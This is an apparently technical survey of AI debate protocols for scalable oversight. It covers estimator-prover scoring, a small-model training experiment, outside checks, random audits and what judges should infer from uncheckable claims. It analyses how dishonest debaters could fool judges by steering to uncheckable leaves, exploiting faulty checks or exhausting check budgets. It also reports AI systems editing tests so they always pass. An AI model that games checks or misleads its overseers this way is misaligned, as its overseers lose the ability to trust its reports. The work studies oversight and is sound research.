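The 2025 account required errors to shrink as they moved up the tree. If the estimator gave each subclaim a probability of 90%, it should give the main claim a higher one, such as 95%. Beth Barnes pointed out in the comments that this requirement rules out any argument in which errors add up, such as a proof that needs every step. The proofs in the corrected version of July 2026 instead allow errors to grow at each level by up to a factor ρ, the same measure of sensitivity that *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* uses.

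An estimator's error on the main claim need not shrink as the prover supplies more evidence. Suppose all the subclaims are true, but the estimator gives a 90% chance that they are all true and a 10% chance that they are all false. It is then off by 10% on every subclaim and on the main claim, however many subclaims there are. The error can be larger when the conclusion depends on the majority of 99 papers. An estimator that is off by 10% on each supporting paper can be off by almost 40% on the conclusion if it doubts the right groups of papers together.

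The corrected proofs offset this growth by setting r to 1/ρ, so that the stakes rise as fast as errors can. An estimator that lies at the top then loses more further down than it saved, and the honest prover is sure of at least

(1/ρ)^(d+1).

With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/256 of the last stake. An argument that needs every step is now allowed, but its sensitivity equals its number of steps, so the guaranteed reward quickly becomes tiny as the argument gets longer. The paper's main theorem still uses the older condition, under which errors halve at each level, so its wording doesn't quite match the proofs.

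### Finding an estimator

The soundness proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. It builds the estimator by repeatedly correcting the errors the prover could exploit, and each correction requires the true answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure, and use it only to show that the resulting estimator would be reasonably small.

"Reasonably small" assumes few subclaims, because the estimator has to give a probability for every combination of answers, and q subclaims have 2^q combinations. Ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, but 99 papers with one subclaim each have about 6 × 10²⁹. This limits how much the prover can rely on large bodies of evidence, which are the easiest way to make an argument stable.

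The evidence also has to be independent. Three articles that repeat one press release count as one piece of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist when every fact has enough independent support, but the judge must have a reason to think the support is independent. Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses theorem Y in a proof of theorem X that only the debaters can see. He found it unclear what would count as independent evidence in that case.

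Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about obfuscated arguments, because the protocol doesn't solve the examples that first revealed the problem. In those examples, it may leave honest but fragile arguments unrewarded along with dishonest ones.

The guarantee also holds only on average over a set of questions, and only if the estimator adapts to the prover's current strategy. The sensitivity protocol of October 2026 has neither limitation, but both protocols rely on an oracle to answer the leaf question.

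### Replacing the oracle with the judge's credence

If the judge cannot check the leaf in the last round, and the organisers cancel that round and award nothing, an estimator can keep up a lie without penalty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't analyse this situation, but the result follows from their payoffs. In each of the three cases in the table above, the estimator could give a true claim a probability of 0%, stay consistent and leave the honest prover with nothing.

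Suppose they use the judge's credence J instead. The last payment to the prover becomes

b × (J − p).

The estimator can keep the prover's score at zero, whatever the prover bets, by stating p = J, the judge's probability. If the estimator knows that production runs the documented version and says 100%, but the judge thinks 70%, a prover that bets "too high" scores 0.3. The scoring therefore rewards the estimator for predicting the judge's probability rather than the truth.

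The bets between levels, which were meant to spread the oracle's knowledge through the tree, then spread the judge's prejudice just as well. The correct pull request from the discussion of best guesses depended on three facts, to which the judge gave credences of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.4. If the judge treats them as independent, an estimator that predicts the judge gives the pull request 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 27%. At the start, the prover therefore averages 0.73 of the reward for answering that the pull request is wrong and 0.27 for answering that it is right.

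Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, raised a further problem: the judge's credences may contradict each other. Steiner imagined people who rate claims as probable when they sound positive and improbable when they sound negative. The estimator might try to predict these ratings, but the prover writes the subclaims, so it can fault the estimator either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting itself.

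For example, the judge might give 80% to "the team kept production up to date" and 30% to "the team never let production fall out of date". The prover can rest the main claim on either wording, and the estimator has to state a probability for the main claim before it knows which. If it says 55%, it is off by 25 points either way. Whatever figure it states, a prover, honest or dishonest, can gain at least 0.25 times the stake on average by choosing the wording with a coin toss. In a debate with one breakdown and r = ¼, this comes to 0.0625, as much as the whole starting reward for a correct answer.

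Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue. He separated two questions: whether human judgments would lead to safe conclusions if someone worked through the entire argument, and whether debate training reproduces those conclusions. Bias can make the human conclusions unsafe however well the debate protocol works. His example was AI systems that do safety research, since people love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work.

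### A test with small models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on a version of the protocol. They took questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover defended the claim that a particular answer was correct and broke that claim into subclaims. The prover and estimator both started as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters. Two stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, served as the leaf oracle, which decided by majority vote over several checks.

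The estimator learned from its Brier score on subclaims that the oracle had labelled. It was updated after every batch, for up to 100 batches, and the prover only after every fifth batch, so that the estimator could keep up with the prover's strategy. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for finding subclaims where the estimator was wrong and for reaching correct final answers.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen prover would probably have done about as well. They also tried models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but the estimators' scores still fluctuated and the provers' rewards stayed near zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days for 120 batches.

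A transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model shows what was going wrong. The prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator had the whole passage but still gave probabilities near 50% at every level. A constant 50% gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25 whether the claims are true or false. That makes it a safe answer for a model that cannot tell which are true, but it gives the prover little to learn from.

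Guan and Hou say that training collapsed into strategies that were uninformative or that exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Their figures fit uninformative strategies better, because the reward of a prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have risen during training, and this prover's reward barely changed. The smallest prover was updated only every fifth batch, so it had at most 20 updates in which to learn.

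They also argue that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale, because incentives that favour honesty at equilibrium may not lead ordinary training to that equilibrium. The worry is reasonable, since the soundness proof gives no practical way to find the estimator. But the models could not write coherent breakdowns or judge subclaims about a text they had in front of them, so they would probably have failed under almost any payoff, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations. Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and the lack of direct training in breaking down claims as limitations. They also did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments.

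Experiments with small models can still show which parts of the protocol fail first. Here the subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the oracle's feedback was noisy and only weakly related to correctness, even though stronger models supplied it. Guan and Hou recommend fixing the oracle first, starting with leaf claims that a program can verify, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage. They would then train the estimator on well-formed subclaims until its probabilities were reliable, and only then train the prover against it.

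## Sending the claim to an outside check

Guan and Hou advise starting with leaf claims that a program can verify. This suggests the fifth rule, which is to send a claim the judge cannot check to someone or something that can. For the locked server, the claim goes to the engineer with a login.

Under this rule, a debater that knows which version production runs does best by saying so. A liar gains nothing by steering the dispute to the server, because it loses there just as it would on a claim the judge can check. The rule works only if the check is accurate and the organisers can afford it. Some claims, like the one about why slinkies behave as they do, have no known check.

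### What a check settles

If the debaters disagree about what a function returns, the organisers can run it, but the result shows only what the function did on one input in one environment. A run on a test machine with the documented library doesn't show what happens in production. The debaters must also be unable to alter the tests. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit test cases so that they always pass, and some of these systems have then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding.

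Several debate experiments check quotations automatically. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), software labels a marked quotation verified if it exactly matches part of the source text, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The instructions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tell the judge not to trust unverified quotations. A match shows that the words occur in the text, but not what they mean there. Without punctuation, "No, prisoners escaped" matches "No prisoners escaped". A debater could also quote "the library returns zero" from a sentence that begins "Before version 3". Michael and colleagues capped the total length of quotations, which leaves little room for context. The debaters in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had to give a web address for the evidence they highlighted. A judge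 with web access could then read the surrounding text, though the page itself can still be wrong.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It can confirm that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement is the one in dispute. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a computer-checked proof of a theorem about debate, proves a statement that differs from the original theorem. It leaves out the original's limits on memory, counts only questions to the oracle as computing time, and defines one condition in a way that makes the theorem slightly stronger. The project's description lists these differences, but a debater that translates its own claim into formal language has a reason to hide differences like these.

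An experiment settles what happened under the conditions tested. In the debate about water squirting from two pipes, the organisers could have drilled holes and measured. But real pipes have friction, and Barnes's argument assumed there was none.

An expert can assess claims that no program can test, but the judge gets only the expert's opinion. Experts may disagree, and the engineer who reads the version number today may not know which version production will run when the pull request takes effect.

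### Asking only what the question means

Barnes and Christiano used a narrower outside check in their physics debates. Some of the problems had more than one reading, and they didn't want the debaters to spend their time arguing over definitions, so they let the debaters put questions to a "question-definer", a person who rules only on what the original problem means. The question-definer sees the questions about wording but not the debate. They should know about as much physics as the judge, and they may read similar problems to learn the usual assumptions, but they don't see the answer to the problem under debate.

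In the locked server example, a question-definer could say whether a "correct" pull request has to work with the documented library or with whatever production runs. If it only has to work with the documented library, the dispute about the server no longer matters. Otherwise, the organisers still need the engineer.

A question-definer cannot say what a debater meant by a vague phrase the debater introduced, such as "the displacement of the iceberg", so cross-examination is still needed to find out. Debaters find it harder to argue for a convenient reading when the question-definer cannot see the debate, but they can still word their questions to suggest one.

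### When the check gives varying answers

A library version has one right answer, and checking a fact of this kind can settle a dispute about something much larger. In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, one debater writes out every step of a computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking the oracle at most one question. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how much of the transcript such a judge has to read. For a computation of about a million simple logical operations, 23 bits are enough, 20 to locate the alleged error and three to check it.

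Many checks do not give the same answer every time. A software test may fail only now and then, and people may disagree about whether a study is flawed. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras model such a check as an oracle that answers yes with some probability. The oracle can represent human judgment, search results, sensor readings or the output of other programs. The conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person.

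In their example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to collect studies, drop those with clear methodological flaws and analyse the rest. The proposer carries out the plan and the challenger watches for mistakes. Each step works as follows:

1. The proposer states the probability p̂ that the oracle would answer yes.
2. The debaters draw a random number between 0 and 1. Each gets a number from a separate copy of the other, and they add the two and drop any whole part, so neither can control the result.
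3. If the random number is at most p̂, the answer to this step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. The challenger can abort the debate if it thinks the proposer has broken the rules, for instance by misstating p̂. The judge then puts this step's question to the oracle r times. The proposer loses if the share of yes answers differs from p̂ by 1/(4d) or more, and wins otherwise.

If the challenger never aborts, the answer to the last step decides the debate. Suppose the proposer leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the challenger aborts, the question goes to human raters, and the proposer wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

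How close it has to be depends on a sensitivity constant K. If the oracle's probabilities change by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K × δ. A plan that takes the average of many people's answers has a low K, because small errors barely affect it. A plan that asks whether an odd number of people said yes has a high K, because one changed answer reverses the result. The published formulas are

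d = ⌈150K⌉ and r = 192 d² log 100,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For K = 1, d is 150 and the allowed difference is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The formula doesn't give the base of the logarithm, but the proof does. It bounds the chance of a bad estimate by 2e^(−r/(192d²)), which comes to 1/50 only if the logarithm is natural. The number of samples is therefore

r = 192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million.

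### A constant in the millions

In complexity theory, this number counts as constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the plan. The judge needs 19.9 million answers whether the plan has a thousand steps or a trillion. But the number grows with the square of K, so for K = 10 it is about 2 billion. If each answer took a minute, raters would need about 166 years of full-time work to give 19.9 million answers. A software test that runs in a millisecond would take five and a half hours.

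The published formula requires more samples than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such estimates, gives the same 2% limit on the error with 32d² ln 100 samples, or 3.3 million. But the theorem guarantees only that the debater on the right side wins at least 60% of the time. To get the right verdict 95% of the time, the organisers would have to take the majority verdict of about 65 debates, which could require 1.3 billion answers under the published formula.

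If the organisers ask fewer people, they must also loosen the threshold. If the true share is 75% and they ask 100 raters, an honest proposer passes only if exactly 75 of them see the flaw, which happens about 9% of the time. With 1,000 raters, a threshold of 2.7 percentage points would let an honest proposer pass 95% of the time, but a dishonest one could then misstate many of its probabilities by a point or two with little risk.

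These costs arise only in training. Once the system is in use, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras would still run the debate, but without consulting people. They would trust the proposer's output unless the challenger aborts.

### Checking at random

If the organisers can't check every leaf, they can check some at random and penalise any falsehood they find. Suppose they check a share c of the leaves. An undetected falsehood earns a debater 1 point, and a detected one costs it a penalty F. Lying then earns, on average,

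(1 − c) − cF.

A debater that can stay out of the dispute and score 0 has no reason to lie if the penalty F is greater than (1 − c)/c, which is 9 when checks happen 10% of the time. But a debater that would lose by being honest would score −1 without lying, so deterring it requires F to be greater than (2 − c)/c, which is 19 at the same rate.

| Share of leaves checked | Penalty needed if honesty scores 0 | Penalty needed if honesty scores −1 |
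|---|---|---|
| 5% | more than 19 | more than 39 |
| 10% | more than 9 | more than 19 |
| 25% | more than 3 | more than 7 |
| 50% | more than 1 | more than 3 |

The inequality in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives the same penalty threshold of 9 if honest and misleading reports take the same effort to produce. It uses the probability of detecting a lie, which is lower than the probability of a check if checks miss some lies. If a check exposes 80% of lies, checking 10% of leaves detects 8% of them. The penalty then has to exceed 11.5 for a debater that could score 0 without lying, and 24 for one that would lose without lying.

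These figures assume that an unchecked lie wins. If the debate is a tie whenever the final claim goes unchecked, an unchecked lie earns 0, and a penalty above 10 deters even a debater that would otherwise lose. So random checks work better with a tie rule than with a judge who tends to believe the liar.

A large penalty is also a problem if the check can wrongly penalize honest debaters. Suppose a check judges a true claim false 5% of the time. With checks on 10% of leaves and a penalty of 19, a debater that should win averages 0.995 × 1 − 0.005 × 19, or +0.90. Checking 1% of leaves with a penalty of 199 gives the same average, but one honest debater in 2,000 loses 199 points. A batch of 100 debates would also have a 37% chance of containing no checks, so training would depend on rare and very large penalties.

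*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for a firm that screens applicants. Once there are enough checks to deter cheating, further checks only harm honest applicants. A firm that loses nothing when it makes false accusations will prefer severe penalties and few checks. The organisers of a debate are in a similar position unless they consider what an honest debater learns from being punished.

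If the lost points go to the opponent, a single check can be worth more than many ordinary wins. If nobody receives them, the game is no longer zero-sum, and both debaters may prefer to avoid disputes that could lead to a check.

### Who should pay?

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026), the party that wants honest reports pays a fixed cost for each check and can check some kinds of report more often than others. Debate organisers likewise have to pay for the engineer's time, but they can also deduct points from debaters who request checks, to limit the number of requests.

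Suppose a check uses up 0.5 points and the challenger loses if nobody checks the claim. If the organisers supply those points, the challenger gains from a check whenever the claim might be false, so it will nearly always ask for one. If the challenger gives up the points for each check it requests, it gains only when the chance that the claim is false is above 25%. But a challenger that is certain the claim is a lie then keeps only half a point of its win.

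Charging whichever side the check proves wrong seems better. The challenger then gains from requesting a check if the claim has more than a 20% chance of being false, and it keeps its full point if it is right. But the honest side would sometimes be charged if the check were inaccurate, and a high fee could make an honest but unsure challenger give up.

### Exploiting the check

Debaters have a reason to steer towards questions where the tool makes mistakes. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the debater on the true side averages +0.9. If the debaters find enough weak spots to reduce its accuracy to 65%, that average falls to +0.3. That is below the +0.4 from a judge who guesses and is right 70% of the time, and the organisers have also paid for the tool.

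A debater may also substitute a related question that the tool can test. A proposer that can't show which version runs in production can instead quote the documentation, run the function on its own machine or prove a theorem about the documented library. These checks may all succeed without resolving the dispute. Before anyone runs a check, the organisers should therefore have both debaters agree on which result would settle the leaf and in whose favour. If they can't agree, the judge has to decide whether the test is relevant, which may be easier than deciding whether the claim is true.

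A debater can also demand checks until the budget runs out. If the organisers allow ten checks per debate and then rule against the proposer when a claim remains unsettled, a challenger with no real objection can dispute ten true facts before disputing the claim about the server. If they rule against the challenger instead, a proposer with a false claim has a reason to waste the checks. Reserving one check for the final leaf prevents both tactics, and penalising the side that was wrong discourages them.

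More checks are not always better, because people make mistakes when they carry them out. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who reviews a claim by one language model. The person accepts the claim after it passes enough checks, and rejects it if it fails one or if the budget runs out. Suppose that, allowing for human mistakes, a false claim passes each check 52% of the time and a true one 98%, independently of other checks. After five checks, the person accepts 4% of false claims and 90% of true ones. After 20, the person accepts almost no false claims but rejects a third of the true ones.

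Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can be more reliable than one large one. In one example, the claim is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can pick one of the schedule's J requirements at random and check it against fixed records. If there is a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, regardless of the model's output. The organiser is also less likely to make a mistake when checking one requirement than when checking the whole schedule at once.

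### Trusting the check

An outside check requires the judge to trust someone else. If a debater passes on the engineer's report, the judge has no more reason to believe it than to believe the server log, since the debater could have invented either. The organisers therefore have to choose the engineer and receive the answer directly.

The debaters and the judge usually can't look inside the outside check. For example, they can ask a person a question, but they can't read that person's judgment like a program. *How to Avoid Debate* quotes UK AISI's alignment team as saying that a result about interactive proofs must "relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The result must still hold if everyone involved can put questions to the same oracle, whatever that oracle answers.

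Some famous results do not hold with every oracle. In ordinary complexity theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a much weaker verifier of any true statement in PSPACE. The proof turns the problem into a polynomial and tests it at random points. This works when the verifier has the whole problem written out, but not when the problem depends on a person's yes-or-no answers, which are undefined at those points. The original debate result holds with any oracle because the second debater points out where to look.

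*How to Avoid Debate* cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that a single prover cannot do this for every computation. If the result depends on every one of many oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all. Spot checks are enough if the result would still hold with some wrong answers, as with a clear majority of published papers. If it would still hold with 5% of the answers wrong, checking 59 answers at random exposes a false result 95% of the time.

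But a theorem that holds for every oracle also holds for a biased one, so it guarantees only that the debate will agree with the oracle, which may be wrong. If 75% of raters see a flaw in a sound caffeine study, a proposer that states 75% and leaves the study out passes the check, and a challenger that knows the study is sound can't win by aborting.

The organisers can measure how reliable a check is by repeating some checks with a slower, better method. For example, after one engineer reads the version from a dashboard, a second could inspect the server itself. The organisers should choose the repeats at random from the leaves where debates actually ended, not from ordinary questions. This works for library versions but is much harder for methodological flaws, where a better method may not exist. Dai raised the same problem about the human error rate in Irving's proposal.

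## What the judge should infer from an uncheckable claim

When no outside check is available, or the organisers have spent their budget, the judge still knows that the debate ended on a claim nobody in the room can check. A debater with a false claim has more reason than an honest one to steer the debate towards such an ending, so the judge might take it as a sign of a lie. Under a tie rule, the ending favours neither side, while under a burden-of-proof rule, the side with the burden loses.

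Bayes' rule gives the amount it should count. Suppose half of all proposers' claims are true, and that 60% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones end in an uncheckable leaf. Out of 100 false claims and 100 true ones, 60 and 20 end this way, so the judge should give such a claim a credence of 20/80, or 25%. In general,

odds of truth afterwards = odds of truth before × (u_T / u_F),

where u_T is the share of true claims that end uncheckable and u_F is the share of false ones. If liars adapt until both shares are 20%, the ratio is 1 and the credence returns to 50%. A judge who began at 70% on the library version should drop to 44% in the first case and stay at 70% in the second.

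These shares are only illustrative. Organisers could estimate real ones from debates on questions with known answers, but the shares would change as the debaters learned how the judge reads them.

### How far liars adapt

Under the proportional payoff, suppose a proposer with a false claim wins with probability w on a leaf the judge can check. The proposer does better on an uncheckable leaf if the judge's credence there is above w. As more liars choose uncheckable leaves, a judge who keeps track of this lowers that credence. Once it falls to w, liars no longer gain by switching.

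Suppose true claims end on uncheckable leaves 20% of the time. If w, a liar's chance of winning on a checkable leaf, is 25%, liars stop switching to uncheckable leaves once 60% of false claims end there, as in the example. That share falls to 20% only if liars have even odds of winning on a checkable leaf. If w is just 10%, all false claims end on uncheckable leaves, and the judge's credence there is 0.2/1.2, or 17%, which is still better for liars than 10%. So an uncheckable ending is most informative when the judge is good at catching lies on checkable claims. An obfuscated argument, which usually ends in a true leaf, undoes this by giving liars a better option.

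### OpenAI's instruction to its judges

In 2019, Barnes, Christiano and their team were unsure what a judge should infer when a debater conceded an objection, challenged one, or raised none. The right inference depends on how debaters decide whether to object or concede, and they decide by predicting what the judge will infer.

The team gave judges a working instruction for debates that ended with rounds to spare because nobody had challenged an objection. Judges were to assume two things:

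1. If the debaters had argued about any of the conceded objections, the judge would more likely than not have accepted it.
2. No other claim was open to an obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted.

The team was "pretty sure" this was wrong. In their example, a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection that has a better than 10% chance of success, so it will raise many weak ones. The honest debater should challenge an objection only if it is more likely to win by challenging than by conceding.

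Suppose an objection has a 15% chance of success. If the honest debater challenges it, the objection decides the whole debate, and the honest debater wins 85% of the time. If the honest debater would win 88% of the time by conceding a minor point instead, it concedes. The judge then assumes that the objection was probably valid, even though it had a 15% chance of success.

A judge who follows the instruction lowers the honest debater's chance of winning after a concession. If that chance is now 70%, the debater will challenge the weak objection and concede only those with a better than 30% chance of success. This change makes the instruction more accurate, but it is still wrong about conceded objections with a 30% to 50% chance of success. It would be right about every conceded objection only if conceding left the honest debater with at most a 50% chance of winning.

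The second assumption fails in a similar way. A debater with a 90% chance of winning has no reason to raise an objection with an 80% chance of success, because its opponent would stake the debate on that objection, and the debater's chance of winning would fall to 80%. The judge would take the debater's silence to mean there was nothing to object to.

In reply to Demski the following year, Christiano made the inference depend on the time left. If neither debater challenges a statement and N further rounds remain, the judge should assume that the debater who made it could have defended it in a debate of N rounds. Christiano called what follows from that "basically the open research question". If the debaters disagree and no time remains, their failure to settle the matter "will mean nothing". This applies to an uncheckable leaf at the depth limit, though the judge may still learn something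 from the earlier moves that led there.

### When evidence exists

Economists face the same circular problem when they study disclosure. The conclusion a buyer should draw from a seller's silence depends on what sellers keep quiet about, which depends on what buyers conclude from silence. Economists usually solve this by looking for an equilibrium, in which each side's expectations about the other are correct.

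*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and wants the buyer to buy as much as possible. He can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport it. Milgrom proved that the salesman reveals everything relevant in every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to whatever he reports. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, so the salesman gains nothing by hiding it.

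*Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith's lecture notes from Stanford, illustrates what economists call unravelling with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 show their grades, an employer expects the rest to average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better to show their grades too, which lowers the average of those who stay silent to 2.45. This continues until the employer expects a silent student to have a 2.0.

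If every true claim had a checkable argument, and the judge knew it, the judge should give a credence of 0 to any claim whose argument ends in an uncheckable leaf. Ruling against the proposer in such cases would never punish an honest proposer. But Milgrom's result requires that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding. In effect, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but a judge cannot verify it when a debater says it.

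Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k pieces of data, which is closer to the position of a judge who reads two to four subclaims per round. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst one reported. By the same reasoning, a judge who sees a proposer rest its case on the server should suspect that it had nothing stronger to offer.

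### When the honest side may have nothing to show

Milgrom left aside the case in which the buyer cannot tell how much the salesman knows. Dye (1985) studied a version of this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asking why managers hold back information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding news from one who never received any, so managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012) quote this answer from Dye's paper in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*.

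Unravelling stops partway when some people may have no evidence to show. Suppose a quarter of Smith's students have lost their transcripts, regardless of their grades. The employer should expect a silent student to have a 2.67, and students below that stay silent. Even if only one student in 100 has lost a transcript, the employer should expect a 2.18 instead of a 2.0. Smith proves that in this kind of model silence always lowers the estimate below the overall average, and that people can withhold more when they are more likely to have no evidence.

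A debater may likewise know that a claim is true and have no checkable argument for it. Let m be the share of true claims in this position, and suppose that every false claim ends in an uncheckable leaf. With even prior odds, the judge's credence should be

m / (1 + m).

This is 0 when m is 0, which is Milgrom's case. It rises to 5% when m is 5%, 17% when m is 20% and 44% when m is 80%. It never exceeds 50%, because a false claim has no sound argument to show, so the lack of one can only count against a claim or make no difference.

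Barnes and Christiano think that experts often know more than they can justify to a layperson, so many true claims could be uncheckable on the questions that debate is meant for. If so, Milgrom's extreme scepticism would be a poor guide for the judge.

### Announcing the inference in advance

The organisers might hope to avoid this circularity by choosing the judge's inference and announcing it. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015), in *Evidence Games*, compared such announcements with ordinary equilibria. In their example, a dean wants to pay a professor as close as possible to what the professor is worth. Half of professors have no evidence of their value and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Professors with bad evidence hide it, so the dean cannot tell them from professors with no evidence and pays everyone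 who is silent their average worth, which is 50.

Paying silent professors 50 minimises the dean's average squared error, at 150. The error rises to 225 if the dean ignores the silence and pays them 60, and to 450 if the dean assumes the worst and pays them 30. Assuming the worst is less accurate here than ignoring the silence because most silent professors have nothing to hide.

Announcing a salary policy in advance does not help. To get professors to reveal bad evidence, the dean would have to pay more for it than for silence, even though professors with bad evidence are worth less. Hart and colleagues prove that committing to a policy in advance makes no difference when the informed party always wants a higher reward and can withhold evidence but not fake it. Similarly, debate organisers could draw liars away from the server only by rewarding an exposed lie more than an uncheckable claim.

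Hart and colleagues apply their result to a defendant's right to remain silent and conclude that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from silence. A tie rule commits the judge to drawing no such inference from an uncheckable claim. By their argument, the rule makes verdicts less accurate if liars end on uncheckable claims more often than honest debaters do, though the organisers may accept the loss of accuracy for other reasons.

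A debater may also stay silent because presenting a checkable argument would use up too many rounds or points. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models observations that go out of date. In that model, any cost of certification prevents full disclosure, and people certify fresh observations but not stale ones. A debater with a month-old deployment record might keep quiet for that reason, even if the record supports its claim. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) find in *Random Disclosure Costs* that a positive cost doesn't always stop unravelling, and that people disclose more as the obstacles get smaller. The judge can therefore infer more from missing evidence when organisers make checkable evidence easier to present.

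These models fit real companies only roughly. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than the theory can explain, perhaps because they worry about lawsuits and their reputations. The models may fit AI debaters better if training rewards the debaters only for the current debate.

### Two debaters who know the same things

A debate has two informed parties with opposite interests, so whichever of them would benefit from a piece of checkable evidence has a reason to present it. If neither presents any, the judge learns that the proposer had no checkable proof and the challenger had no checkable refutation.

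Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, studied an arbitrator who hears a plaintiff and a defendant and cannot verify how much either knows. Unravelling "has no force" in this setting, and the arbitrator's decision rule should depend on how well informed the parties are.

The 60% and 20% from the first example would arise in a debate where proposers can prove 80% of true claims in a checkable way, but challengers can refute only 40% of false ones. An unsettled claim is then probably false, because a true one would usually have been proved. If challengers could refute 95% of false claims, only 5% of false claims would remain unsettled, and the judge's credence in an unsettled claim should be 20/25, or 80%. The burden of proof therefore belongs on the side that would more often have checkable evidence if it were right.

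In the RSA-2048 debate, likewise, an opponent's failure to find a mistake in the short primality proof counts in the proof's favour.

### What each mistake costs

Even with the right credence, the organisers still have to decide whether to act on the claim. Let A be the cost of accepting a false claim and R the cost of refusing a true one. Accepting costs (1 − p)A on average and refusing costs pR, so they should accept if

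p > A / (A + R).

Suppose merging a faulty pull request leads to 40 hours of repairs, and holding back a sound one causes 10 hours of delay. The judge should then accept only if its credence that the request is sound is above 80%, so 70% isn't enough. If the uncheckable ending lowers the credence to 44%, refusing loses an average of 4.4 hours and accepting loses 22.5. Having an engineer spend half an hour looking at the server would take less time than either. At a credence of 25%, acceptance makes sense only if a wrong refusal does more than three times as much harm as a wrong acceptance.

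Zhang and colleagues in effect make refusal the default, to limit the influence of a persuasive model. They point out that in experiments with a single human adviser, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. This default suits work where wrongly accepting a claim is worse than wrongly refusing one.

In training, a wrong verdict can also change how debaters behave later. Wrongly accepting a claim rewards a lie and encourages more of them, while wrongly refusing one punishes an honest debater for a claim it could not make checkable. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, an honest proposer that loses the fraction m of debates that end unsettled and wins the rest averages 1 − 2m. That is +0.9 when m is 5%, but −0.6 when m is 80%. A proposer that can choose its claims would then learn to avoid whole subjects, including some where it knows the answer.

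### Who chooses the path

What the judge should infer from a debate that ends at an uncheckable claim can depend on who chose the path there. If the proposer chose it, the ending may be a sign that the proposer is lying, because liars steer toward uncheckable claims and honest proposers avoid them if they can. A challenger who chooses the path will dispute a checkable falsehood if it knows of one. If the proposer's claim is true, there is no falsehood to dispute, so the challenger looks for an uncheckable step instead. In that case, ending at an uncheckable claim may be a sign that the proposer's claim is true.

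The table is the author's analysis. It assumes even prior odds and a penalty of 1 for the less serious mistake, 2 for the more serious one, and 0.3 for using an outside check, which is assumed to be always right. The rule in brackets is the best one if no check is available.

| Who chooses the path | True claims that end uncheckable | False claims that do | Credence | Preferred rule if wrong acceptance costs more | Preferred rule if wrong refusal costs more |
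|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 5% | 100% | 5% | Against the proposer | Against the proposer |
| Proposer | 80% | 100% | 44% | Outside check (against the proposer) | Outside check (for the proposer) |
| Challenger | 5% | 20% | 20% | Against the proposer | Outside check (against the proposer) |
| Challenger | 60% | 20% | 75% | Outside check (for the proposer) | For the proposer |
| Organisers, at random | 20% | 20% | 50% | Outside check (against the proposer) | Outside check (for the proposer) |

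When the proposer chooses the claim and nearly all true claims have checkable arguments, the judge can rule against an uncheckable claim without much thought about the harm a wrong verdict would do. When most true claims lack such arguments, the verdict depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be, and a check is worth about 0.4 to 0.6, well above the burden of running it. If the judge thinks the claim is 50% likely to be true, a tie matches that belief and can serve as the training reward, but someone still has to decide whether to merge the code.

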